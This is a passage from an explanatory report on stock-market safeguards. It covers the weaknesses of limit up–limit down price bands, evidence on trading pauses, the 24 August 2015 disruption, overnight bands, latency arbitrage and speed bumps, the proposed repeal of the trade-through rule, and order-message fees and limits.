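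### Falls that never reach a band

The reference price follows the market down, so only a fast fall reaches the band. If a share falls steadily by r percent a minute and trades at even intervals, its five-minute average is roughly its price two and a half minutes ago. Therefore:

gap between average and current price ≈ 2.5 × r

The gap reaches 5% when r is about 2% a minute. A slower fall can go on indefinitely. The table follows a $40 share that begins to lose 1.5% of its current price every minute:

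| Minutes since the fall began | Price | Five-minute average | Lower band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $40.00 | $40.00 | $38.00 |
| 5 | $37.09 | $38.53 | $36.60 |
| 10 | $34.39 | $35.72 | $33.94 |
| 20 | $29.57 | $30.71 | $29.18 |

The share loses 26% in 20 minutes and never touches the band.

This calculation assumes that the reference price updates continuously, but the processor replaces it only once it has been in place for 30 seconds and the new average differs by at least 1%. The reference price can therefore be up to 1% out of date, which lowers the critical speed to roughly 1.6% a minute. The share in the table would still stay above the band, by about ten cents. Averaging over trades instead of over time has the opposite effect if trading speeds up as the price falls. The latest and lowest prices then count for more, so the band drops faster and the share can fall faster without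 reaching it.

The 2010 breaker had nearly the same weakness, since its threshold of 10% in five minutes also works out to 2% a minute. For large companies, LULD is stricter than the 2010 breaker about sudden falls but no stricter about steady ones.

How much this matters depends on the cause of the fall. A fall of 1.5% a minute gives buyers minutes instead of seconds to react. If the whole market fell that fast, the 7% market-wide threshold would halt trading after about five minutes, but a single share falling alone has no such additional safeguard. Dalko (2016), in *Limit Up–Limit Down*, reviewed 43 empirical articles and concluded that LULD works against wild price swings but not against fast, orderly price moves set off by manipulation such as spoofing (placing deceptive orders to push the price).

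### Pauses that nobody needed

The SEC expected the bands to cause fewer pauses than the old breakers, because a brief shortage of buyers could end within the 15 seconds. Moise and Flaherty tested this by counting pauses in periods when each rule was fully in force. These are their averages per trading day:

| Period | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2012 to April 2013, 2010 breakers | 0.44 | 0.49 |
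| June to August 2013, LULD for Tier 1 only | 0.16 | not reported |
| May to August 2014, LULD for all | 0.21 | 29.19 |

Trading pauses became half as common in large companies' shares, as intended, but about 60 times as common in Tier 2. Moise and Flaherty suggest that one reason was that LULD's bands were narrower than the old trigger, particularly in Tier 2. The other reason was a flaw in how the trading day began.

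Many small companies' shares and funds don't trade in the opening auction, so at 9:30 a.m. there is no trade to use as a reference price. The original rule used the midpoint of the opening quotes instead. That is harmless for a busy share, but if the only quotes for a $10 share are an offer to buy at $5 and an offer to sell at $30, the midpoint is $17.50, and the normal price of $10 lies far outside the bands. The timing of the pauses fits this explanation. About a quarter of Tier 2 pauses came in the first 15 minutes of trading, when the bands were twice their normal width, and over a third came in the next five minutes, just after the bands narrowed.

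Amendment 10, which the SEC approved in 2016, replaced the midpoint with the previous day's closing price. Hughes, in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*, found that pauses then became more than 75% less frequent. The reduction was largest in Tier 2 and in the first 30 minutes of the day, where the flawed reference prices had caused problems. A calmer market could also have reduced pauses, but it is hard to think of a cause other than the amendment that would produce this pattern. Evidently, most of the pauses in the preceding years had not protected anyone.

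The numbers have since risen again. In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states, and 10,763 of them (about 11%) became pauses, or 43 per trading day. That is more than in the summer of 2014, although the market now has more listed funds, and since February 2020 the bands no longer double in width at the opening. The LULD Plan Operating Committee estimates that Tier 2 companies priced at $3 or more accounted for about two thirds of the pauses. The roughly 1,000 large companies in Tier 1 together had only about one pause every two or three days. There were also just over a million straddle states, but these mostly reflect wide quotes in thinly traded shares.

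The committee, made up of the exchanges and FINRA, concluded that the bands need no adjustment. Its counts can show that the rule operates steadily, but not whether the pauses helped.

### What a pause does to prices

To measure that, researchers have to separate the effect of a pause from the effect of the price move that caused it. Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, made the most careful attempt. They began with all 1,513 Nasdaq pauses between June 2010 and June 2014, under both the old rule and LULD, and kept the 195 with enough trading before and after to measure. For comparison, they found 1,755 occasions between January 2009 and May 2010 when the same shares moved more than 5% in five minutes and no rule stopped trading. They compared how trading conditions changed in the hour before and the hour after each event.

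The pauses attracted traders willing to oppose the price move. In the run-up to a pause, the number of shares on offer at the two best price levels was about 25% higher than in the comparison events. After trading resumed, the balance of orders shifted against the earlier move. The order book also refilled during the pause, with new buy orders after price falls and new sell orders after rises. Traders were fairly serious about these orders, eventually cancelling about 70% of them, compared with over 80% of orders in normal trading.

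But the pauses did not calm the market. After a pause, volatility was about twice as high as in the comparison events and stayed higher for about half an hour, while spreads were about 20% wider for an hour. Both measures were also higher before the pause, which Hautsch and Horvath interpret as a magnet effect.

The comparison probably overstates the harm. Events entered the comparison group after a move of only 5%, while the 2010 breaker paused a share only after it had moved 10%. Some of the paused shares were therefore probably in worse trouble from the start, which would raise volatility both before and after the pause. The increase in orders against the price move is harder to explain this way, since traders would presumably be more cautious in a more volatile market.

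A share that fell because of bad news should stay down when trading resumes after a pause, but one that fell because buyers were only briefly missing should recover. Moise examined LULD pauses from January to April 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and found that prices reversed in 76% of cases in Tier 1 and 79% in Tier 2. Moise and Flaherty had found a higher rate of reversals in Tier 1 in 2014, but from only 16 pauses.

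The reversals suggest that most pauses interrupt temporary shortages of buyers, like the one on 6 May 2010. They also mean that the 15-second wait is often too short for buyers to return. We can't tell from the reversals alone whether the five-minute pause brought buyers back or they would have returned anyway. Moise also found higher trading costs when a limit or straddle state led to a pause than when it didn't, but shares that failed to recover within 15 seconds were presumably harder cases already.

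The most direct evidence on extreme prices is a study by Jonathan Brogaard and Kevin Roshak, which Moise and Flaherty summarise. It covers 2009 to 2012 and found that the 2010 breakers made extreme price moves rarer but prices less efficient. Together, the studies suggest that pauses prevent some absurd prices and bring in some opposing orders, but leave investors with a rougher half-hour of trading afterwards.

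### Cancelling trades afterwards

US exchanges can also cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, those at prices obviously out of line with the market. On 6 May 2010 they settled on a cutoff of 60% only after the market had closed. Someone buying a collapsing share could not have known at the time that a purchase at a 55% discount would stand and one at a 65% discount would be cancelled. Fear of cancellation was one of the reasons trading firms gave for withdrawing. The SEC approved numerical guidelines for cancellations that September.

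Moise and Flaherty found no overall reduction in cancelled trades compared with the period of the 2010 breakers, although price bands should make cancellations less necessary by preventing the worst trades. With LULD fully in force, there were about 7 more cancelled trades a day in Tier 1 and about 10 more in Tier 2. As a share of all trades, cancellations stayed at 0.0011% in Tier 1 and fell slightly in Tier 2, from 0.0018% to 0.0015%.

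Part of the explanation is that the two sets of rules did not match. For Tier 1 shares above $50 and Tier 2 shares above $25, the bands were wider than the guidelines for cancellation, so a trade could be inside the bands and still count as an error. The data also include trades cancelled for other reasons and miss some genuine errors. And cancellations in Tier 2 fell markedly in the summer of 2013, before LULD applied there, so something other than the bands was affecting the numbers. The finding is good evidence that LULD did not end everyday errors, but little evidence of how it would work in a repeat of 6 May, when nearly all the cancelled trades were at prices that the bands would now rule out.

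### 24 August 2015

LULD's most serious failure came on 24 August 2015, when it paused many securities at once. US shares fell steeply at the opening that morning, though not far enough for a market-wide halt. Volatility triggered 1,278 trading halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, about three halts each.

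Most of these products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a collection of shares and trade like a share. Arbitrage normally keeps an ETF's price close to the value of its holdings. If the fund becomes cheaper than the shares it holds, traders buy the fund and sell the shares until the gap closes. To do that, they need to know what the shares are worth and be able to sell them. That morning, the exchange's own safeguards delayed the start of trading in nearly half of the New York-listed shares that ETFs held. Arbitrageurs could not value the funds reliably or balance their risk, so they had good reason to stay away, and many funds fell much further than their holdings.

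The pauses then made recovery harder. Suppose a fund whose holdings are worth $100 reopens in a thin auction at $70. That becomes its new reference price, so with a 10% band nobody may pay more than $77. Buyers who rush in to correct the mistake push the price to the top of the band and may set off another pause, which is how bands that limit a fall can also keep a price too low.

Late openings cannot be the whole explanation. All Nasdaq shares opened on time, but the price of a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index still swung violently. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no halt.

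Still, the day revealed a problem that studying one share at a time would miss. Each pause may be sensible for its own security, but prices depend on one another, and many pauses at once deprive traders of the information and hedges they need to keep the remaining prices right. This collective failure arose from the interaction of safeguards rather than of trading programs. Later data fit this account. Hautsch and Horvath found that a share's price moved less closely with the market and its industry after a pause. Moise found that in early 2020 the S&P 500 fund SPY had bigger price jumps on days when more of the index's companies were halted, even after controlling for expected market volatility. That is a correlation, though, and bad days could cause both the halts and the jumps.

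The exchanges responded by changing how trading restarts. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* proposed longer halts, to give buy and sell orders time to balance, and adjustments to the doubled bands to allow a smoother recovery. Under the original rule, other exchanges could resume trading ten minutes after a pause began even if the listing exchange had not reopened the share, so trades could take place before new bands were available. Amendment 12 revised the reopening process to prevent this, and a commentator in Markets Media's *SEC moves amend circuit breaker rules* expected it to reduce repeated pauses in the same share or fund.

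### Bands for trading at night

LULD has so far applied only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. in New York. Several US exchanges now have permission to trade almost around the clock, including Nasdaq and the newer 24X, which may open 23 hours a day, five days a week. The night session is due to start on 6 December 2026. Few traders are active at night and spreads are wide, so a single large order can move a price a long way.

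The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) therefore approved price bands for 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., with the same expected starting date. Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026) notes that overnight trading could begin without the amendment.

The bands use two reference prices, the official closing price and the price of the last standard-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m.:

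lower band = the lower of the two prices − 20%

upper band = the higher of the two prices + 20%

If a share closes at $50 and bad company news takes it to $45 by 7:45 p.m., its bands are $36 and $60. Each band must also be at least $3 from its reference price, or $1 for shares that close below $1. The limit for a $10 share is therefore 30%. Funds that use borrowing or derivatives to multiply an index's returns get proportionally wider bands.

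In this first phase the bands stay fixed all night, and reaching one does not trigger an automatic pause. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the exchanges expect too few traders at night for a reopening auction to produce a sensible price. The listing exchange may halt a share if it sees a need, for instance when orders keep arriving outside the bands, but the share then stays halted for the rest of the night session. The bands end at 4 a.m. so that prices can respond freely to company news, which often comes out before the market opens. No LULD bands apply for the five and a half hours between then and the start of regular trading.

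The 20% figure comes from private trading venues that already operate at night. Using data from one of them, Blue Ocean, the exchanges estimated that the new bands would affect about one security on an average night, and less than 0.1% of trading volume. Blue Ocean rejects orders beyond 20%, so the exchanges counted trades beyond 18% instead. Trading may also change once the large exchanges open at night, which is why they describe the arrangement as temporary.

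For the second phase, they plan bands that move when a price stays stuck at one. The bands may also be narrower, and their percentages may differ between the two tiers. They intend to propose this phase in time for it to start by the last quarter of 2027. Moving bands are based on an average price, which needs a steady flow of trades to calculate. *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading* (2025), from MEMX, another US exchange, suggested that only a handful of the more liquid shares might benefit from moving bands at night.

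The amendment does not extend the market-wide circuit breaker to overnight trading. The breaker works only between 9:30 a.m. and 4 p.m., so if shares lost 10% at 2 a.m., it would halt trading only after the opening bell, much as on 16 March 2020. Until then, the listing exchanges would decide on halts share by share. If prices fell steeply overnight, index futures could again be stuck at their overnight limit while shares kept trading within much wider bands. Arbitrageurs would then lose one of their main ways to hedge, as they did when so many shares were halted on the morning of 24 August 2015.

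## Deliberate delays and batch auctions

Halts and price bands take effect only when prices move a long way. Latency arbitrage, which means trading against out-of-date quotes before they can be updated, goes on all day in calm markets and usually takes a cent or less per share, so it triggers neither. Some exchanges have tried to remove the reward for being slightly faster by adding a speed bump, which is a deliberate delay on some or all orders, or by holding auctions at fixed intervals.

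### The race for speed

The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim made the case for such changes in 2015. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2020) explains that they traced sniping to the way exchanges handle time. An exchange accepts messages at any instant and processes them one by one. When public news reaches many firms at almost the same moment, one firm's message is still processed first, and that firm takes the whole profit. Often the news is a price change in a related market. When the E-mini rises, for example, the fund SPY should be worth more a moment later. Budish, Cramton and Shim estimated that sniping between S&P 500 futures and funds was worth about $75 million a year.

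Take the earlier example of a market maker who loses $8 when a sniper buys 200 shares at $10.01 just after news has lifted their value to $10.05. Suppose that N equally fast firms see the news, including the market maker. The market maker sends a cancellation and the other N − 1 firms send orders to buy. Each message is equally likely to arrive first, so the market maker escapes only one time in N:

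expected loss = $8 × (N − 1)/N

With five firms the expected loss is $6.40, and with ten it is $7.20. Matching the snipers' speed is therefore little protection.

The market maker has to recover the loss from ordinary investors. If they trade 4,000 shares with the market maker between one such piece of news and the next, then with five firms the break-even charge is 0.16 cents a share. But the market maker could also give up quoting and snipe other people's quotes, winning one race in five and earning $1.60 on average. Quoting has to pay at least as well as that, so the charge rises to $8 per 4,000 shares, or 0.2 cents, however many firms take part. (This ignores the tick size and the fact that a wider spread makes sniping slightly less profitable.)

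Each firm also has to decide how much to spend on speed. Suppose two firms split $10 million a year in sniping profits, and a faster connection costs $3 million. If only one firm buys it, that firm wins every race. The table gives each firm's yearly profit in millions of dollars:

| | B buys speed | B does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A buys speed | A 2, B 2 | A 7, B 0 |
| A does not | A 0, B 7 | A 5, B 5 |

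Each firm earns more by buying, whatever the other does, so both buy and each ends up with $2 million instead of $5 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The profits from sniping don't shrink as firms get faster, because quotes still go stale and one firm still reaches them first. *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, a set of slides on the argument, describes the profits as looking like a constant. Firms therefore face the same choice with every new technology. They have paid for microwave links, because signals travel faster through air than through glass fibre, and have competed for rooftop space near exchanges.

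### How much sniping costs

For years nobody could measure sniping across a whole market, because ordinary market data record only the messages that change the order book and so leave out the firms that lost a race. Aquilina and O'Neill worked at the UK's financial regulator, which can require exchanges to hand over data. With Budish, they obtained every message about the 350 largest London-listed companies over nine weeks in 2015, including failed orders and cancellations. An order that arrives after the quote has gone, or a cancellation that arrives after the trade, shows that a firm raced and lost.

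For the 100 largest companies, Aquilina and colleagues found an average of 537 races per stock per day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). These margins are so small that in about 4% of races the runner-up's message had reached the exchange first, and random variation in the exchange's computers reversed the order. Races accounted for 22% of trading volume, although the average race was worth only about £2.

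Six firms won 82% of the races and also lost 87% of them, so they were mostly racing one another. Snipers won about 90% of races, and market makers cancelled their quotes in time in only 10%. That fits the example above, in which the market maker is outnumbered. But many of the losing market makers were probably also slow, since firms outside the top six supplied 58% of the liquidity that snipers took in races.

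The researchers estimated the cost to investors by dividing race profits by the value of trading outside races. The result was 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. Investors in these shares paid just over 3 basis points in effective spread, the cost of trading measured from actual transaction prices. Without sniping, trading could be about 17% cheaper if market makers passed on the whole saving.

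Latency arbitrage profits across all UK shares came to about £60 million a year. The worldwide estimate of $5 billion is much rougher because it assumes that other markets resemble London in 2015. The London data disprove an industry lobby group's earlier claim that widespread latency arbitrage is a myth. Large investors bear most of the cost, and Aquilina and colleagues accept that it is too small for ordinary households to worry about when they save for retirement.

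Rain provides separate evidence that speed differences widen spreads. Only a few firms can use the microwave link between Chicago and New York, and rain disrupts it. *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?*, a research review by Aramian and Comerton-Forde (2023), reports that Andriy Shkilko and Konstantin Sokolov found narrower spreads during these disruptions. The dis­ruption is the only obvious reason rain would make shares cheaper to trade.

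### Whom to delay

The simplest speed bump holds every message for the same time. By itself it does nothing about sniping, because an order that arrives 5 microseconds ahead of a cancellation also leaves the delay 5 microseconds ahead. Exchanges have therefore mostly chosen delays that apply to some messages and spare others:

| Exchange | Introduced | Who waits | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
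| IEX, US | 2013 | Everyone, with an exception for pegged orders | 350 microseconds |
| Aequitas NEO, Canada | March 2015 | Traders taking liquidity | 3–9 milliseconds |
| TSX Alpha, Canada | September 2015 | Mainly traders taking liquidity | 1–3 milliseconds, random |
| NYSE American, US | July 2017 | Everyone | 350 microseconds |
| Eurex, Germany | June 2019 | Traders taking liquidity | 1 or 3 milliseconds |

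IEX delays messages by sending them through a coil of optical fibre. Aramian and Comerton-Forde point out that the delay is not quite the same for everyone, though people usually describe it as uniform. The exception is pegged orders, whose prices IEX adjusts automatically to follow the best prices on other exchanges. IEX receives market data from those exchanges without the delay, as the SEC noted in 2020, so when the best prices fall, it lowers the price of a pegged buy order at once. A sniper who saw the same fall may have sent an order to sell at the old price, but that order leaves the coil only after the pegged order's price has changed.

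The length of the delay suits this purpose. The US stock exchanges keep their computers in three New Jersey data centres, and signals take roughly 143 to 304 microseconds to travel between them by fibre, according to the SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026). A delay of 350 microseconds therefore lets IEX learn of a price change before anyone can exploit it there. A market maker who sets prices directly does not get this protection, because its price updates also pass through the coil.

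An asymmetric speed bump delays only orders that would trade immediately and lets cancellations through. With a delay of 3 milliseconds, a market maker who reacts up to 3 milliseconds later than the fastest sniper can still cancel in time and avoid the $8 loss. A slower market maker is exposed, and the snipers still race one another to the quote.

Some exchanges randomise the delay. When the delay is fixed, a lead of 5 microseconds wins every race between two snipers. If the exchange holds each order for a random time, with every length between 1 and 3 milliseconds equally likely, then:

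chance that the leader wins = 1 − ½ × (1 − lead/range)²

If random delays range over 2,000 microseconds, an order with a 5-microsecond lead has a 50.25% chance of arriving first, so the lead gives almost no advantage. But depending on the exchange's rules, a sniper may be able to send several copies of an order and benefit from the shortest delay. Random delays also make it harder for brokers to get their orders to several exchanges at once. None of these delays affects the separate race to be first in the queue at a given price, which wide tick sizes encourage.

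Budish, Cramton and Shim wanted a bigger change, called frequent batch auctions. In place of continuous trading, the exchange holds an auction at short intervals, perhaps every tenth of a second. Market makers usually have time to cancel before the auction. If one fails to, four snipers who each want the 200 shares must outbid one another, which pushes the auction price up to about $10.05. The market maker then sells at a fair price and loses almost nothing. A faster firm has an advantage only when news arrives just before an auction:

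share of news that a faster firm can exploit = speed advantage / length of interval

If auctions run every tenth of a second, a 10-microsecond speed advantage is only 0.01% of the time between them. The drawback is that everyone has to wait for the next auction and can't be sure of the price until then.

No large stock exchange has made batch auctions its main way of trading. Some European exchanges hold periodic auctions during the day, but Aramian and Comerton-Forde report that their design differs from the proposal and that they have won little business. Exchanges also have a financial reason to preserve the race for speed, since they sell the data feeds and connections that fast traders need. The SEC cites an estimate by Budish and others that US stock exchanges earned at least $555 million from market data and $437 million from connections in 2015. Only part of that revenue depends on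 speed, but an exchange would risk losing that part if it made speed worthless.

### What the tests found

HFT firms keep their technology budgets secret, so market data can't easily show whether speed bumps reduce spending on speed. To test this, Khapko and Zoican (2019), in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, built a laboratory market. They recruited 56 undergraduates at the University of Toronto, who played 32 rounds in groups of three. In each round a computerised market maker left a stale quote, and the first student to reach it won 100 coins. The students received 10 or 20 coins, which they could keep or spend on speed. A student who spent nothing took five seconds on average to reach the quote. Spending everything cut this to between half a second and two seconds, depending on the group's technology. The computer took five seconds on average to cancel the quote, and if it did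 so before any student reached it, nobody won.

Without a speed bump, students spent 75% of their coins on speed. A delay that applied equally to the students and the computer left spending unchanged, as theory predicts. An asymmetric delay, which applied only to the students, reduced spending by about 20%, and lengthening that delay by two seconds reduced spending by roughly another 8%. Random and fixed delays had about the same effect, although Khapko and Zoican had expected a random asymmetric delay to increase spending, since a fast student could benefit when rivals' orders happened to be delayed longer.

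Students trading over seconds are very different from HFT firms, so the exact percentages mean little. But the race continued because the students were competing with one another as well as with the computer, and an asymmetric delay does nothing to reduce competition among them. That reason should apply to real markets too.

Studies of real exchanges have looked mainly at liquidity. TSX Alpha introduced a random delay in September 2015 and exempted offers to trade above a minimum size. This let market makers there watch trading on other Canadian exchanges and cancel their quotes on Alpha before incoming orders reached them. Researchers disagree about whether the delay harmed the wider market. According to Le Moign's *Securing Passive Liquidity* (2024), Chen, Foley and colleagues found that spreads increased by 0.6 basis points. Anderson and colleagues found no harm across the market, and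 a later version of their study found slightly better liquidity. They also found that frequent users of Alpha got more of their orders filled.

The disagreement is hard to settle because Alpha changed its fees when it introduced the delay, and neither study can fully separate the two effects. Alpha began paying traders who took liquidity and charging those who supplied it, which probably attracted orders from small investors.

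Eurex provides a cleaner test. In June 2019 the German derivatives exchange began to delay orders that take liquidity in French and German share options. (An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a set price.) For French options, the delay was 3 milliseconds. Many of the same options also trade on Euronext in Paris, which added no delay. Le Moign compared trading on the two exchanges during 2019, five months before the change and seven months after it. For options that trade on both, these were the estimated effects:

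| | Spread | Depth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eurex | −8.5% | +17.3% |
| Euronext | −7.2% | +23.7% |

HFT activity on Eurex also fell. The improvement on Euronext is surprising because, in a model by Michael Brolley and David Cimon, snipers move to the exchange without a delay and widen spreads there. Le Moign suggests that traders who moved from Eurex may have increased competition on Euronext.

Something else may have improved trading in these options at the same time. For options that trade only on Eurex, HFT activity fell but Le Moign found no other effect, although protection from sniping should have helped market makers there too. A study by the French regulator found narrower quoted spreads in those options but no change in what traders actually paid. The evidence that the delay did no harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that it caused the whole improvement. The results also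 may not apply to shares, which trade far more often. Eurex's French options averaged about 1,600 trades a day in total, spread over thousands of contracts, while French shares on Euronext averaged more than 323,000.

Two studies found that spreads across the US market narrowed after IEX became a full stock exchange in 2016. One, by Edwin Hu, estimated a reduction of about 3%. But IEX had used its delay since 2013, when it was a private trading venue. Its legal status changed in 2016, so the studies measure the effect of a new exchange with a delay, not the delay alone. IEX also handled only about 2% of US trading when Aramian and Comerton-Forde reviewed the evidence, which makes a large effect on the whole market less plausible.

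In 2016, the European exchange Aquis went further and banned firms that trade for their own account from taking liquidity, which amounts to an infinite delay for snipers. Spreads on Aquis fell by 11% and adverse selection by 16%, according to a study that Aramian and Comerton-Forde cite. But Aquis lifted the ban in 2023, saying that without aggressive HFT orders, liquidity had eventually fallen and orders had taken longer to fill.

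### Fairness and the trade-through rule

An asymmetric speed bump delays some types of message but not others, whether they come from a sniper or an ordinary investor. Suppose an investor wants 1,000 shares and finds 500 on each of two exchanges, one of which delays buyers by 3 milliseconds. The investor sends both orders at once, and the exchange without a delay fills its order immediately. The market maker on the other exchange sees that trade, guesses that more buying is on the way, and cancels its offer before the delayed order gets through. The investor gets only half the shares, despite not sniping anyone. If the delay is fixed, a broker could send the delayed order 3 milliseconds before the other, but a random delay makes that difficult. Anyone proposing to slow down AI agents also has to decide whom to slow.

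Defenders answer that market makers who feel safer will quote better prices, so investors gain overall. Cboe made this argument in 2019 when it proposed a delay for EDGA, one of its US stock exchanges. The plan would have imposed a delay of up to four milliseconds on orders that would otherwise trade immediately, while letting market makers change or cancel their quotes at once. CFO's *Cboe Speed Bump Runs Into SEC Road Block* (2020) reported that supporters said this would reduce the advantage of firms with costly microwave networks. Opponents expected market makers to "fade away" from their quotes. The SEC's Investor Advocate objected that the plan favoured one set of traders, according to Mondaq's *Office of Investor Advocate Recommends SEC Disapprove Proposed Trading Speed Bump*.

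The SEC refused EDGA permission for its delay in February 2020. According to Zwirb's (2020) summary of the decision, the exchange had not shown that the delay would avoid unfair discrimination between traders. EDGA had the burden of proof, so the refusal doesn't establish that the delay would have harmed anyone.

Later that year the SEC (2020) approved a new IEX order type, which IEX reprices automatically when its software predicts that the market price is about to change. IEX argued that the order type is fair and protects large investors as well as market makers. Under EDGA's plan, anyone could have cancelled a quote without delay, but only a firm watching the market millisecond by millisecond could have benefited. IEX instead watches the market for its users. The two designs are still similar for a trader whose order is waiting, because the price may move away in either case.

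The trade-through rule also pushed US exchanges towards short delays. This part of Regulation NMS generally stops an exchange from trading at a worse price than a "protected" quote elsewhere. Protection is valuable to a small exchange because others can't trade past its quote and brokers have a strong reason to connect to it. Only quotes that traders can access immediately are protected, and in 2005 the SEC interpreted "immediately" as ruling out any intentional delay. Katten's *SEC Approves IEX as a National Securities Exchange* explains that other exchanges could have ignored IEX's quotes under that interpretation.

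In June 2016 the SEC changed its position and accepted delays too short to impair fair and efficient access to the quotes, in its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Automated Quotations Under Regulation NMS* (2016). It approved IEX as an exchange at the same time. An exchange that wanted a longer delay still risked losing protection for its quotes. Batch auctions throughout the day faced a further problem because the rule exempts only single-price auctions at the opening, reopening and close. Other auctions have to respect the protected quotes on every other exchange.

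### The proposed repeal

In June 2026 the SEC proposed repealing the trade-through rule. It argued that fast connections between exchanges have made the rule unnecessary, and that brokers would still have a duty to seek the best terms for their customers (Morrison Foerster, *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements*, 2026). An SEC official expected the repeal in the first quarter of 2027, according to *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026).

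Repeal would abolish the category of protected quotes, and with it the requirement that they be available immediately. Exchanges could then try longer delays or all-day batch auctions without losing a protection that their competitors keep. The SEC suggests that the rule may have pushed exchanges towards ranking orders by price and time rather than using other designs. But an exchange would still need SEC approval for a new delay, and would have to show that it doesn't discriminate unfairly. EDGA failed that test, so repeal would help batch auctions, which treat everyone alike, more than asymmetric speed bumps.

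Ending quote protection could also hurt the small exchanges most likely to experiment. The US now has 17 stock exchanges, up from eight in 2005, and ten of them each have less than 1% of trading by value. The SEC estimates that a broker spends about $5.7 million a year on data and connections to reach them all. If quotes were no longer protected, brokers could drop the exchanges they find least useful, such as slow ones with few orders. Having fewer exchanges might slightly reduce sniping, because a market maker who quotes a share on all 17 has 17 quotes to cancel whenever the share's value changes.

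## Charges and limits on order messages

Order messages cost traders almost nothing but use computing capacity that everyone shares. *Throttling hyperactive robots* (Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, 2018) compares this problem to road congestion. To reduce this congestion, some exchanges and regulators have charged for order messages or limited their number. Many of them also hoped to discourage spoofing, the placing of deceptive orders.

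### Why traders cancel most orders

Traders cancel about 97% of orders in US stock markets before the orders are filled, according to *Algos gone wild* (Khomyn and Putniņš, 2021). SEC figures for 2013 show that they cancelled 90% within one second. *Algos gone wild* shows that honest market making can produce very high cancellation rates, so these rates are not necessarily a sign of misconduct.

In their model, a market maker can watch various sources of information, such as the price of an index future, and replaces its quotes when a source shows that the share's value has changed. Watching costs money for data and computing. A market maker who doesn't watch will sometimes trade at an outdated price. Suppose that a source changes N times a minute, that U of those changes are useful, and that T trades take place each minute. If processing each change costs c and a trade at an outdated price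 costs k, the source is worth watching when:

T × U/(T + U) × k > N × c

The fraction U/(T + U) is the chance that useful news has arrived before a given trade, so the left side is the loss avoided per minute. When computing gets cheaper, c falls and market makers watch more sources.

After each useful change, and after each trade, the market maker replaces its offer to buy and its offer to sell on all M exchanges where it quotes. If U now stands for the useful changes in all the sources it watches, then:

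messages per trade = 2 × M × (U + T)/T

With 40 useful changes and 10 trades a minute, the market maker sends 20 messages per trade if the share trades on two exchanges, the average for US shares in 1998, and 100 if it trades on ten, the average in 2018. Small exchanges receive the most messages per trade, because they get as many updates as the large ones but few of the trades. An exchange with 2% of the trading in this share would receive 500 messages for each of its trades.

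The data broadly fit the model, although they show only correlations. Messages per trade were about 8% higher for each additional exchange on which a security traded, and higher for volatile shares. Exchange-traded funds had far more messages per trade than shares, because a fund's value changes whenever one of its holdings does. Counting only messages that changed the best prices, Khomyn and Putniņš found an average of 349 per trade for funds and 17 for shares.

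In 2018, 17% of the observations were above the level the model predicts for ordinary market making. Regulators could look for manipulation in those observations first, though a simplified model will misjudge some cases. A single limit for every security would mostly catch funds and small exchanges.

### Ratios, fees and resting times

The order-to-trade ratio compares the order messages a trader sends with the trades it completes. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/566* (2016) defines it in two ways:

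ratio by number = total number of orders / total number of transactions − 1

ratio by volume = total volume of orders / total volume of transactions − 1

Submitting or cancelling an order counts as one order in this calculation. Changing an order counts as two, because it amounts to a cancellation and a new order. Exchanges calculate both ratios for each member and each security at least once per trading session. A member breaks the limit if it exceeds the maximum for either ratio.

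Suppose a trader enters 30,000 orders in one share in a day. Of these, 200 trade in full and the trader cancels the other 29,800. The EU ratio by number is:

(30,000 + 29,800)/200 − 1 = 298

Under the fee that Milan's exchange introduced in April 2012, the same trader would have had a ratio of only 150, because the exchange counted the orders a firm entered and ignored cancellations. Friederich and Payne (2015), in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, describe the charges. A firm paid one euro cent for each order beyond 100 per trade, so this trader would have paid:

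(30,000 − 100 × 200) × €0.01 = €100

The rate rose to 2 cents for ratios above 500 and to 2.5 cents for ratios above 1,000, but no firm paid more than €1,000 a day. Oslo's exchange introduced its own fee in September 2012 and did not count orders that stayed unchanged for more than a second. If the trader left 18,000 of its orders unchanged that long, its Oslo ratio would be 60. That is below Oslo's threshold of 70, so a trader who did this all month would pay nothing.

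A cap is stricter than a fee, which lets a trader exceed the threshold and pay. Farmer and Skouras's *Minimum resting times and transaction-to-order ratios*, written for the UK government, reviews a version of the cap in which a trader at the limit has to complete a trade before entering another order. A minimum resting time prevents a trader from changing or cancelling an order until it has been in the book for a set time, but does not limit the number of messages.

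Resting times make sniping easier, since a market maker who sees bad news can't withdraw its quote until the time is up. Farmer and Skouras estimated the cost by assuming that an aggressive trader waits until the end of the resting time and then trades if the price has moved in its favour:

expected loss per trade = trade value × volatility per second × √(resting time in seconds / 2π)

If prices have a volatility of 2% over an eight-hour day, their volatility over one second is about 0.012%. A one-second resting time would then cost market makers about €0.94 on a €20,000 trade, or €940 million a year over a billion trades, Farmer and Skouras's figure for annual trades in Europe. They thought anything from €100 million to €5 billion was plausible. Because volatility grows with the square root of time, a resting time of a quarter of a second would still cost half as much as a full second.

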